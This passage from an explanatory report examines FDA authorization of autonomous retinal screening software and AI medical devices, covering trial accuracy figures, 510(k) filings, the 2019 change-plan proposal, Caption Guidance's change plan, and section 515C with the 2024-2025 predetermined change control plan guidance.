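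The algorithm stayed the same, but AEYE Health ran two new studies because an algorithm that works well on one camera's pictures may do worse on another's. In both studies, according to the FDA (2024) summary, people who had never photographed an eye took the pictures and could submit them up to six times. A professional photographer then took wide-field photographs and an OCT scan for the reference standard.

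The first study enrolled 317 people and found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%. The second enrolled 362 and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%. Its sensitivity fell to 90% when the reference standard included the OCT scans. About 99% of participants got a result, and roughly nine in ten did not need eye drops.

Neither study was enriched, and only about 12% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. The positive predictive values, 68% and 53%, are therefore more realistic than those from enriched trials. But each study had only around 40 people with the disease, so the sensitivity estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that start at 79% and 80%, or at 77% with the OCT scans. In the second study, the software also did significantly better in people under 55 than in older people, who are more likely to have retinopathy and cloudy lenses.

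### iPredict-DR and a less sensitive newcomer

The latest product in the class is iPredict-DR, from iHealthScreen in New York. According to the FDA database, the agency received the filing, K253704, on November 24, 2025 and cleared it 220 days later, on July 2, 2026.

iHealthScreen tested the software on 871 people. The FDA (2026) summary gives a sensitivity of 85.6% (184 of 215) and a specificity of 91.8% (602 of 656). The company counted people whose reference photographs the graders could not read as having the disease, unless the software could not read their images either. This probably made the software look less sensitive than it is. The summary also has a plain error in its definition of disease: it puts level 20 on the severity scale among both the negative and the positive grades. Eyenuk's filings start the positive grades at level 35.

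| System and camera | People studied | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, Topcon NW400 (2018) | 819 | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| EyeArt, Canon CR-2 (2020) | 655 | 94.4% (eyes) | 86.3% (eyes) |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon NW400 (2022) | 531 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| AEYE-DS, Optomed Aurora, first study (2024) | 317 | 92% | 94% |
| AEYE-DS, Optomed Aurora, second study (2024) | 362 | 93% | 89% |
| iPredict-DR, iCare DRSPlus (2026) | 871 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

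On these figures, the newest system is slightly less sensitive than IDx-DR, the system from 2018. The difference is under two percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of about 200 people with the disease. But iHealthScreen chose IDx-DR as its predicate rather than EyeArt or AEYE-DS, whose reported sensitivities are higher. Under the 510(k) route, applicants must show equivalence to one legally marketed device of their choice. New systems can therefore join the class for years without its standard of accuracy rising.

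The predicate was the version of IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2021, which had no clinical trial of its own. The equivalence of a product that reached the market in 2026 therefore traces back to data from patients IDx enrolled in 2017.

### Four changes and four filings

Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, filed for the first changed version of IDx-DR on December 11, 2020. Most of the changes were to the interface. The new version moved the imaging instructions from a printed guide to the screen, checked image quality during the exam and let the operator resubmit poor images. Innolitics' *K203629* page also lists a training mode, support for a standard medical image format and a dark display. The analysis software changed only in how it handled exams with the wrong number of left-eye and right-eye images.

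Digital Diagnostics submitted software tests and a usability study to the FDA, but no new clinical data. In the study, untrained operators took good enough pictures using the new screens. The review took 181 days, according to 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's records. The original De Novo review, for a type of product the agency had never authorized before, took 89 days, partly because IDx-DR had Breakthrough status then. These figures count calendar days, including any time a company spends answering the agency's questions.

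For the next version, IDx-DR v2.3, Digital Diagnostics ran the new software on the data from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *K213037* page lists a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, both within a percentage point of the original results. The review took 269 days, according to 510k Database's *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3*.

| Filing | Received and cleared | Days | Main change | Clinical evidence |
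|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, K203629 | Dec. 2020, June 2021 | 181 | On-screen guidance and image-quality feedback | None new |
| IDx-DR v2.3, K213037 | Sept. 2021, June 2022 | 269 | New software version | Reanalysis of the 2017 trial |
| EyeArt v2.2.0, K223357 | Nov. 2022, June 2023 | 226 | New image-quality module, one more camera | New study of 171 people, and reanalysis of the first trial |
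| AEYE-DS, K240058 | Jan. 2024, April 2024 | 106 | Handheld camera | Two new studies |

Eyenuk's filing for EyeArt v2.2.0 is the most detailed example of how a company has to prove that a change is safe. Eyenuk had updated the module that judges image quality and added live feedback for the operator and support for the Topcon NW400 camera. It first ran the old and new versions on the same stored photographs from the original trial, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

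| On the first trial's photographs | EyeArt v2.1.0 | EyeArt v2.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes with a result, after eye drops if needed | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Eyes with a result, without eye drops | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Sensitivity | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 86.1% |

The new version could read more eyes with almost no change in accuracy. (The accuracy figures for v2.2.0 leave out 18 eyes that Eyenuk counts elsewhere as readable. Putting them back moves neither figure by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.)

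Stored photographs can't be used to test how operators respond to live feedback or how the software performs with a new camera. Eyenuk therefore also ran a new study at six sites that had supplied none of EyeArt's training data, and photographed the same patients with both makes of camera. With the Topcon, EyeArt flagged 68 of 72 diseased eyes and cleared 226 of 248 healthy ones, a specificity of 91.1%. With the Canon cameras, the specificity was 86.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify testing each camera.

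The same filing narrowed the group of patients EyeArt is for. The 2020 clearance covered adults who had not been diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy, so a patient with known mild disease could have the test. Under the 2023 clearance, patients must have no retinopathy diagnosis, as with IDx-DR. When comparing the two versions, Eyenuk treats the camera as the main difference and does not discuss the narrower group.

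Reusing an old trial, as Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk both did, is cheap and allows a fair comparison between software versions. But the results become less convincing with each reuse, because a company that knows how its software did on a set of images can choose, even unintentionally, changes that suit those images. Neither company has reused a trial often enough for this to be a serious worry, but a company that updated its model every few months would soon need data from new patients.

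The reviews took 196 days on average. Digital Diagnostics had a filing pending for 450 of the 553 days between December 2020 and June 2022, which resulted in two new versions. If the company had wanted to correct or improve v2.3 during its nine-month review, it would have had to amend the filing or start another.

Judging by the changes listed in the summaries, at least three of the four filings left the disease-detection algorithm unchanged. The companies changed cameras, image checks and screens. The algorithms may not have needed retraining, or the prospect of a long review may have deterred the companies. The database is not enough to tell, because it omits changes that companies decided against and small ones that they are allowed to make without filing.

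### No autonomous retinal system has a change plan

None of the four products has an authorized change plan. The FDA's database records whether the agency authorized one for each clearance, and the entry is "No" for the latest clearance of IDx-DR, EyeArt (510k Database's *K223357 EyeArt v2.2.0*), AEYE-DS (510k Database) and iPredict-DR.

The entry is also "No" for the first EyeArt clearance, although Eyenuk had submitted a "change protocol" to allow for updates and improvements. The special controls require such a protocol, but it is not a change plan, and Eyenuk still had to submit a new filing two years later when it changed the image-quality module and added a camera.

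The absence of change plans is partly a matter of timing, since IDx-DR's last clearance came six months before Congress added such plans to the law. But the other three products each received at least one clearance after the law changed, and iHealthScreen filed nearly three years after it. The public record doesn't show whether these companies asked for a plan and failed to get one or never asked.

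A predetermined change control plan would have suited some of these changes. AEYE Health could have named the handheld camera in its 2022 filing, along with the studies it would run and the accuracy the system would have to reach. It would still have needed to recruit and photograph about 680 people, so the plan would have saved only the 106 days of review, a useful but modest gain for a new camera. A plan would save more time for a company that already had the data it needed to test each new version.

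Autonomous diagnosis and preapproved change have therefore developed separately, at least in retinal products. There is not yet a retinal example of what happens when a company can make preapproved changes to an autonomous product without a new FDA submission.

### The limits of the class

The choice of products and cameras in this class has grown much more than the range of diagnoses. All eight authorizations are for diabetic retinopathy, and the only new diagnostic result in eight years is EyeArt's finding of vision-threatening disease.

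The regulation covers software that evaluates images of the eye to identify "retinal diseases or conditions", so an autonomous test for a retinal disease other than diabetic retinopathy might fit the definition if its manufacturer had clinical data for that disease. IDx-DR cannot serve as a predicate for software that diagnoses diseases outside the retina, such as skin cancer, because the intended use would be different. The manufacturer of such software would have to make a new case that its mistakes are tolerable.

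That argument would often be harder to make than it was for IDx, because few other diseases progress slowly and already call for a yearly exam. The retinal authorizations are a precedent for how to test an autonomous system, but they give little reason to expect the FDA to accept the same error rates for other diseases.

### Accuracy outside the manufacturers' trials

The studies behind these clearances took place under better conditions than many clinics can offer, including the use of eye drops to dilate pupils. Based on EyeArt v2.2.0's results without the drops, a clinic that never dilates pupils should expect no result for about one eye in nine.

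Results can also depend on who takes the pictures. When three operators each photographed the same people for Eyenuk's 2020 filing, their results for more than mild retinopathy agreed in 90% of eyes. Agreement was 91% in a similar test by iHealthScreen and 95% in one by AEYE Health. The first two tests varied the camera unit as well as the operator.

The best-known independent comparison is now five years old. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies on about 310,000 photographs from nearly 24,000 patients of the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. Only one of the seven had FDA authorization at the time. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against VA graders' judgments from routine screening. The researchers did not reveal which company had which score.

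Eyenuk (2021) objected that a comparison with human graders measures only agreement, because the graders may themselves be wrong. It argued that measuring an algorithm's true sensitivity would require a reading center to grade the patients on the scale used in the pivotal trials. Eyenuk sells one of these systems, but its point is fair, and an imperfect reference standard may well have lowered the scores. It does not explain the differences between them well, because all seven algorithms read the same photographs and were compared with the same graders, and the best detected far more of the disease than the worst. Some of that gap may come from where each company set its cut-off. Even so, a clinic could not assume that one product would perform like another, which is a reason for the FDA to require a trial from each manufacturer.

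### Whether patients benefit

An accurate test helps a patient only if it leads to treatment the patient would otherwise have missed or received too late. The manufacturers' trials were not designed to measure this and did not follow patients to see who got treatment or kept their sight.

In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an autonomous AI exam during a diabetes clinic visit or a referral to an eye care provider with education about why the exam matters. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. The FDA has authorized IDx-DR and its successors only for adults, so the trial is better evidence about convenience than about use within the label.

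The main result was almost guaranteed, since the AI group had the exam on the spot. The follow-up visits are more informative. The software gave 25 of the 81 people in the AI group an abnormal result, and 16 of those 25 (64%) then saw an eye care provider. That is much higher than the 22% in the other group, but those 25 had a strong reason to go because they had just learned that something might be wrong with their eyes. The trial did not measure vision.

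Suppose 100 people in a clinic have more than mild retinopathy. If software with a sensitivity of 87% tests them all and 64% of those it flags see a specialist, about 56 reach one. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would increase that number to about 61. Keeping it at 87% but persuading 80% of the flagged patients to go would increase it to about 70. At these rates, telephoning patients and helping them book appointments could do more good than a substantially better algorithm.

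## The 2019 proposal and Caption Guidance, an early AI device with a change plan

The companies that changed their retinal systems filed with the FDA each time, as the ordinary rule required. The agency had already suggested an alternative in April 2019. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper, proposes letting manufacturers change AI software under a plan that the agency has reviewed in advance.

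The ordinary rule already made frequent retraining slow. Continuous learning is a harder problem because the software has no finished version for the FDA to review.

The paper was an early request for comments and was not binding. The FDA warned that it might need new legal authority to fully carry out the idea, and Congress did not write change plans into law until December 2022. More than a hundred manufacturers, industry associations and others commented, according to JD Supra (2019). Their support varied, and many asked the agency to clarify its expectations and align them with standards that industry groups were already developing.

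### What the FDA proposed

A manufacturer would submit two documents with its original application. The SaMD Pre-Specifications list the changes the company expects to make. (SaMD stands for "software as a medical device", which means software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device.) The FDA described them as drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original product. The Algorithm Change Protocol sets out how the company will make those changes and control their risks. It has four parts:

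- **Data management.** How the company will collect new data, establish the reference standard, and control access to the test data.
- **Retraining.** Which parts of the algorithm may change, and what result in training triggers a full evaluation.
- **Performance evaluation.** The measures, the statistical analysis and the targets a new version must reach. If the company reuses test data, it should limit how much it learns about them each time.
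- **Updates.** How the company will release new versions, whether every user will get the same one, and how it will tell users about them.

The FDA later renamed both documents and added a third.

| 2019 term | Current term | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SaMD Pre-Specifications | Description of Modifications | What will change |
| Algorithm Change Protocol | Modification Protocol | How the company will build and test each change |
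| No separate document | Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together |

The first two barely changed in substance. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a set of slides by an FDA official, still explains them as the "what" and the "how". The Impact Assessment fills a gap, because two changes that are harmless separately may interact.

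If a change stayed within the plan, the manufacturer would test it, record it, update the labeling and release it. The manufacturer would also report periodically to the FDA on its updates and on how the software performed in use. A change outside the plan would normally need a new submission, but if the intended use stayed the same, the FDA might instead do a "focused review" of a revised plan.

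The FDA was willing to consider plans for better performance, for new inputs (such as scans from another maker's machine), and for some changes related to intended use. The last of these was the boldest part of the proposal. In one of the paper's examples, software that identifies early signs of a disease becomes accurate enough to aid in definitive diagnosis. Such changes had to stay within the use the agency had authorized for that type of device. A company could not use a plan for software that monitors healing scars to make it diagnose melanoma. FDA policy has since become stricter, and Paulsen lists as a condition that any change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

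### The skin-lesion app

One of the FDA's hypothetical products is a phone app for dermatologists. It analyzes a photograph of a skin lesion and describes the lesion's physical characteristics. The dermatologist then decides whether the lesion is benign or malignant. The manufacturer's plan covers improvements in sensitivity and specificity, and use on other phones with similar cameras.

In the first scenario, the company collects data from the app's use and retrains a copy that no customer has. The copy does better in the protocol's tests, so the company updates the labeling, tells users about the improvement and releases the new version without further FDA review. Later it finds that two more phone models meet the plan's camera criteria and that the app works equally well on them, so it can add those phones without further review too.

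The company then wants to offer patients a version of the app that analyzes lesions as before but tells them whether to see a dermatologist. This change falls outside the plan, and the FDA might require a new submission. The agency reasoned that giving the app to patients creates many risks that the plan had not considered.

The algorithm could be identical in both versions, but a different person acts on the result. A dermatologist who disagrees with the app can overrule it, but most patients have no basis for doing so. Dermatologists would still diagnose the patients who came in, but the app would influence which patients did. If it wrongly reassures someone who has a melanoma, a dermatologist may not see the lesion until it has grown.

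Moving the app to patients would also make the old accuracy figures misleading. Suppose the app has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 20% of the lesions in a dermatologist's office are malignant, about 53% of the app's positive results are correct. If only 1% of the lesions that people photograph at home are malignant, that figure falls to about 4%. The 4% figure assumes that patients take photographs as good as a dermatologist's.

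The FDA did not rule out a plan that included patient use from the start, but the manufacturer would have to specify in advance how it would test the app with patients. Passing those tests would take most of the work required for a new application.

The real devices of this kind were much more restricted. *Introduction and Panel Overview* (Chen, 2022) describes two that the FDA had approved, MelaFind and Nevisense. Both were then in class III and were for dermatologists to use as an additional aid in assessing possible melanoma. A later FDA order on reclassifying such devices still concerns their use by physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer.

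### Where the other examples draw the line

The paper includes two more hypothetical products: an alarm that sounds when an intensive care patient is becoming unstable and a program that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes.

| Product | Change | Within the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion app | Better sensitivity and specificity | Yes |
| Skin-lesion app | Two more phone models | Yes |
| Skin-lesion app | Version for patients | No |
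| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity | Yes |
| Intensive care alarm | Warning 15 minutes ahead | No |
| Feeding-tube checker | Alerts to nurses as well as radiologists | Yes |
| Feeding-tube checker | Detecting pneumonia | No |

The nurse alerts show most clearly how a plan could move software a step toward autonomy without a new review. At first the program only moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Once it reaches an accuracy threshold set in the plan, it may also alert nurses to check the patient when its confidence that a tube is misplaced is high. The software's result can then have an effect before a doctor has looked at the image. The step is small, because the alert goes to a professional at the bedside and the radiologist still reads the X-ray. The company had also specified the change and its threshold in advance, which the maker of the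 skin app had not done for use by patients.

Manufacturers can get advance approval only for improvements they can foresee, and the intensive care alarm shows why this is a weakness. The company retrains the algorithm to raise its sensitivity. That fails, but the new version can detect instability 15 minutes before it begins. This could help patients more than the intended improvement, but the plan does not cover prediction and its tests were not designed to measure it, so the FDA might have to review a new plan first.

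### The update problem

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen described what they called the update problem. Once a regulator has found an algorithm safe and effective, it must choose between authorizing only the version it tested and authorizing an algorithm that may keep changing.

If the regulator authorizes only the tested version, the evidence continues to apply to the product doctors use, and doctors can learn where the software tends to go wrong. But the company can't quickly correct a fault it discovers, and data drift may still lower the software's accuracy.

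Allowing an authorized algorithm to change lets developers improve it faster, but each update makes the original trial weaker evidence about the current version. A hospital might also fail to notice that a program it has used for years now makes different mistakes.

The FDA responded by authorizing the tested version together with a limited set of changes and a procedure for testing them. This is a reasonable compromise if the tests would catch a harmful change. Otherwise, the plan lets a company release worse software with the FDA's permission. The quality of the tests therefore matters more than the number of changes allowed.

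Another argument is that a regulator should assess the whole system of software, users and setting, because tests on stored data would not show how staff respond to the software or whether they have time to act on it. An alarm with fewer false positives may help more than its accuracy figures suggest if nurses start to trust it, or less if they stop checking on patients whose alarms are silent. The nurse alerts for feeding tubes would be of little use on a ward with too few nurses to answer them.

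Every hospital is a different system, but the FDA authorizes products and could hardly review each product again for every ward. A company would also lose most of the benefit of a change plan if it had to repeat a clinical trial for each small update.

The FDA has taken some steps in this direction. In its 2019 paper, it allows for tests "with clinicians in the loop" where appropriate and expects companies to monitor performance in real use. Paulsen's slides include ten principles of good machine-learning practice that the FDA issued with the British and Canadian regulators. One is to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI Team", and another is to test devices under clinically relevant conditions. The slides also quote three authors on the FDA's perspective, who argue that AI should be monitored where it is used. The agency required a plan for managing performance after release as a condition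 of authorizing one product, a program that estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

These measures add evidence about users and settings, but the FDA still authorizes a product and decides case by case how much of that evidence it needs.

### Caption Guidance

Caption Guidance is software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Caption Health, formerly Bay Labs, sent the FDA a De Novo request in August 2019, and the agency granted it, together with a change plan, on February 7, 2020.

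The FDA had already reviewed change plans for several gene-sequencing tests, according to the 2019 discussion paper, so Caption Guidance was not the first medical device to have one. It may have been the first AI device with one, but the FDA does not describe it that way in its decision summary. *Caption Health's Regulatory Journey*, a case study from the Digital Medicine Society, places it "among the first". It is safest to call it the earliest prominent example of an AI device with a change plan after the 2019 proposal.

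In a heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, the operator holds a probe against the patient's chest and tilts, turns and slides it until the right part of the heart comes into view. Specialists called sonographers usually do this, and their training can take two years. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN190040)*, which Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* page reproduces, describes four features that help someone without that training:

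- A quality meter shows how useful the current image is likely to be for diagnosis.
- On-screen instructions tell the operator how to move the probe.
- Automatic capture records a clip when the software predicts that the quality is good enough.
- If that never happens, the operator can save the best clip so far.

Caption Guidance does not make diagnoses. Its labeling warns that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images, and the regulation the FDA created for this type of device requires the same warning on every later device of this type. Caption Health has separate software that measures how well the heart pumps. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* covers that product, which belongs to a different device type whose name includes change plans.

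This made Caption Guidance a relatively safe product for trying a change plan. If a new version gave worse instructions, a cardiologist would often notice the poor images and ask for another scan. The FDA listed delays, longer exams and unnecessary procedures as the main risks. If a new version of IDx-DR missed more disease, no doctor would be reading the images to notice.

### The nurse study

In the pivotal study, eight registered nurses with no specialist ultrasound training each scanned 30 patients with the software's help. They had two days of training, with five to six hours of instruction and practice. A sonographer then scanned the same patients on the same ultrasound system without the software. Five cardiologists independently judged whether each exam was good enough for particular assessments. The first four assessments in the table were the study's main goals.

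| What the cardiologists had to assess | Nurses' exams of sufficient quality | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle | 98.8% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Function of the left ventricle | 98.8% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% | 88.1% to 96.9% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Function of the right ventricle | 91.3% | 85.7% to 96.8% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 77.0% to 89.7% |
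| Size of the inferior vena cava | 57.5% | 41.5% to 73.5% |

The nurses did very well on the main goals, but not on the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. The confidence interval for that vein is much wider than 240 exams would normally give, which suggests that results varied a lot between nurses or between the cardiologists who judged the exams.

Individual clips were weaker than whole exams, with 59% to 93% of the nurses' clips reaching diagnostic quality, depending on the view. An exam can be sufficient even when some clips are not, because several views show the same part of the heart. A separate program that estimates how well the heart pumps could produce a result from 65.5% of the nurses' exams and 85.1% of the sonographers', so the software did not make the nurses equal to specialists.

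When cardiologists made the four main assessments from both exams, they reached the same conclusion in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases. This is reassuring, although high agreement is easy to reach on a finding that few patients have, such as fluid around the heart.

The study shows that nurses with this training and software can take useful images. It had no group of nurses who scanned without the software, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the training.

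### What the plan allowed, and how it grew

The public summary of the original plan is two short paragraphs long. Caption Health would improve its algorithms under a protocol meant to stop changes from harming the software's performance. It would test the algorithms mainly without patients, with "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing" of whether they still gave the right instructions for moving the probe. The FDA did not publish the plan's measures and pass marks.

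The tests for changes were therefore much less demanding than the test for authorization. The FDA authorized the original software after nurses had used it on 240 patients, while tests of a new version mainly had to show that the algorithm worked. The whole-system objection applies here, because a correct instruction can still confuse a nurse.

Caption Health returned to the FDA three times over the next five years.

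| Cleared | Filing | What the FDA reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | K200755 | A new version of the software |
| September 2020 | K201992 | A revised change plan, with identical software |
| January 2025 | K243065 | A wider change plan |

Caption Health did not use the plan for the first updated version, although the FDA had authorized the plan only ten weeks earlier. Innolitics lists extra instructions for the operator, changes to the quality meter and automatic capture, and custom scanning protocols. Some of these changes went beyond improving the algorithm, which may be why the company filed separately. Caption Health tested the new version with 25 users, 16 of whom had never scanned anyone. The summary does not mention the plan.

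The September 2020 filing changed only the plan. According to Innolitics, the company had to train, tune and lock every new algorithm before release, and the plan did not allow continuous learning in the field. The first well-known plan to follow the 2019 proposal therefore excluded the continuously learning software that had prompted the proposal. The revised plan covered additional views of the heart and more ultrasound systems with similar screens.

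By 2025 the product was called Cardiac Guidance. The FDA cleared a plan that covers retraining of the core algorithms, more views, new kinds of instructions (such as how the patient should lie or breathe), and mobile devices. The plan also added two tests that the 2020 plan lacked: a validation study with the intended non-expert users, and human factors testing of whether people can still perform critical tasks. These tests largely meet the whole-system objection for this product, but it had spent more than four years under a plan without them.

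According to DiMe's case study, Caption Health used the plan to move the software to new hardware and improve its algorithms without new submissions, which saved time and money. The case study is favorable to the company's strategy and gives no dates, test results or estimate of the savings. The FDA summaries don't include performance results for any version released under the plan, so outsiders can't check whether the changes helped.

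It can be hard to confirm whether a device even has a plan. In its January 2025 clearance letter, the FDA states that it reviewed and cleared the plan, but its database entry for the same filing has "No" in the field for an authorized plan. The field is also "No" for the autonomous retinal systems, but this discrepancy makes that weaker evidence that none of them has a plan.

The FDA's 2021 *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) Action Plan* kept the two-part change plan from the discussion paper. The agency published draft guidance for manufacturers in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024.

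## What the law and the 2025 guidance allow a change plan to cover

When the FDA authorized Caption Guidance's change plan in 2020, no statute mentioned such plans. On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates medical devices. The section explicitly authorizes the agency to accept change plans and leaves most of the detail to guidance.

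### What section 515C waives

A significant change to a cleared device ordinarily needs a new 510(k). The threshold is lower for PMA devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a PMA supplement (an application to change an approved device) unless an exception applies. Under section 515C, the manufacturer can skip either filing if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already cleared or approved.

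The section applies to every kind of device, so a plan could cover manufacturing changes to a product with no software. Paulsen describes it as "self-executing", meaning the FDA could start accepting plans under it without writing regulations first. It provides only for the 510(k) and PMA routes. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on its existing De Novo authority and expects to write special controls that may include requirements for the plan.

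The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use and, for a 510(k) device, substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), the transcript of a webinar for industry, also lists the condition that the device "remains safe and effective without any change". This probably means that the device must be good enough when the FDA authorizes it, so a company could not sell a weak product by promising to fix it with planned updates.

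The FDA may attach three kinds of requirement to a plan:

- labeling that users need to operate the device safely as it changes
- notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan
- performance requirements for the changes

The FDA can choose whether to use these powers, so how strict a plan is depends on what the agency asks for in each review.

A change plan removes the need for a new submission, but the FDA's December 2024 guidance still expects the manufacturer to generate the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The 2019 proposal would have had companies report periodically on their updates. The 2024 guidance does not ask for a report on each change, so the FDA may first see the test results during an inspection or in the company's next submission.

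The FDA therefore depends heavily on the company's quality system, which is its set of internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting a device. The agency must refuse a plan in a PMA application if it finds that the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance only in some cases, such as when poor compliance is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health.

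If a company departs from its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", the legal terms for a product the company may not sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A company may skip a planned change without departing from its plan, and it may also file a new submission for a planned change.

### Why a later device is compared with the older version

Section 515C requires a competitor that names a device as its predicate to compare its own product with the device as the FDA cleared or approved it, before any changes under a change plan. For example, if an autonomous retinal system has a sensitivity of 87% at clearance and retraining under its plan raises this to 91%, the competitor must compare its product with the 87% version.

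The most likely reason for this rule is that the FDA has examined the evidence only for the earlier version. Nobody outside the first company has reviewed the results for the 91% version, and the competitor may have no access to them. The rule also prevents the competitor from using a weaker version as its benchmark if a series of permitted updates had reduced the sensitivity to, say, 85%.

But the competitor also doesn't have to match the improvement, so the rule gives the FDA no new way to raise the standard for a class as its products get better.

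The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it through another 510(k). In that filing, the manufacturer must compare the current device with the version that preceded the planned changes, and should summarize the changes it has made. The FDA does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate, but it needs to understand how the current device performs. How well this review checks accumulated changes will depend on how much current performance data the agency requests.

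### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 guidance

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It published a new final version on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

The December 2024 version differs from the draft mainly in scope, which grew from machine learning to AI in general. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports little change in the kinds of modification the FDA would accept or in the required parts of a plan. Most of the additions concerned procedure. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, describes a new section on tracking versions. The FDA also added advice on labeling and public summaries, and clarified what it expects companies to monitor after release. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* connects some of the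 procedural changes with a separate August 2024 draft, which extends change plans to devices without AI.

The August 2025 version replaced the December text but seems to have changed little of substance. The FDA's summary lists the same three parts of a plan and the same routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart, example scenarios, and advice on labeling and new submissions, all of which were in the December text. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the new version followed public input but does not identify any resulting changes.

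The FDA had already edited the December text without changing its date. A transcript of the original, Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), lists "gender" among the patient characteristics that data should represent, where a later FDA copy has "sex". The December text also took its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation may have been one reason for the new version, although the FDA's summary doesn't give a reason.

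Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, although Brown and Szewczyk write about what a plan "must" include. The statute limits a plan to changes within the device's intended use. The guidance advises keeping the list of changes short, but a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA, Health Canada, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have also agreed on five principles for change plans. Under these principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices* dates them to August 2025, but a National Academies timeline of the FDA's work on AI places them in 2023, almost two years before the new guidance. The principles are general enough to fit three legal systems, but the FDA's authorization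 of a plan does not allow a company to change its device in Canada or Britain.

### What a company can put on the list

The first part of a plan, the Description of Modifications, lists each change, the reason for it, and the test it must pass. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify and validate. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job for the people who use it. Officials in the FDA webinar warned companies not to list every change they might make.

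A company could propose to retrain its existing model on new photographs from the same cameras, aiming to raise sensitivity by a stated amount without reducing specificity. That would be specific enough for the FDA to judge whether the proposed test would detect a failure, whereas a proposal to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

The FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

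- **Measured performance.** Retraining on new data of the same kind to make the device more accurate.
- **Inputs and compatibility.** Support for another make of scanner or a new operating system, or a limited new input such as the patient's age.
- **Some changes in use.** Authorization for a particular group within the population the device already covers, once the company has enough data on that group.

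Every change should be intended to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA also generally expects the device to stay within its indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients it is for, because it finds most changes to them too hard to assess in advance. It might make an exception for use with an additional device or component.

The FDA applies these limits case by case, weighing the benefits and risks of each device, so it might accept a change for one product and refuse the same change for another. It recommends that manufacturers discuss a plan with the review team before filing, but feedback at that stage does not authorize the plan.

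The company must also explain whether people or software will implement each change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, including continuous learning, which Caption Guidance's 2020 plan excluded. It suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. Paulsen lists other questions the agency would probably ask, such as how the company will monitor performance over time and how it will update the labeling after the software changes itself.

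Automatic updates are harder to fit into a plan because the software, rather than engineers, would have to obtain reliable reference diagnoses, test the new version and decide whether to release it. A mistake in those steps could affect patients before anyone noticed. The guidance does not rule out continuous learning, but none of its example scenarios involves a model that updates itself, so it does not show what an acceptable plan would look like.

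The description should also make clear whether every user will get the same version. The FDA allows local changes that adapt a device to one hospital or even one patient, if the company explains which local conditions justify them. A local version might suit a hospital's patients better, but the hospital may have too few patients to test it well. If a local version detects 45 of a hospital's 50 cases, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The hospital could not tell whether that version was better than one with a sensitivity of 85%.

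### How the company builds and tests a change

The second part, the Modification Protocol, has the same four components as the 2019 protocol: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The company should cover all four for every change on its list, although several changes can share a method. The FDA suggests a table that matches each change with its methods, so that a reviewer can spot any change that lacks a test.

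Data management begins with keeping three sets of data apart. Developers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose among a few candidate versions, and test data to measure how well the chosen version works. In the December 2024 text, the FDA says test data should be independent of the other two sets and should generally come from several sites. Otherwise a model could score well because it had learned the peculiarities of one hospital's scanner.

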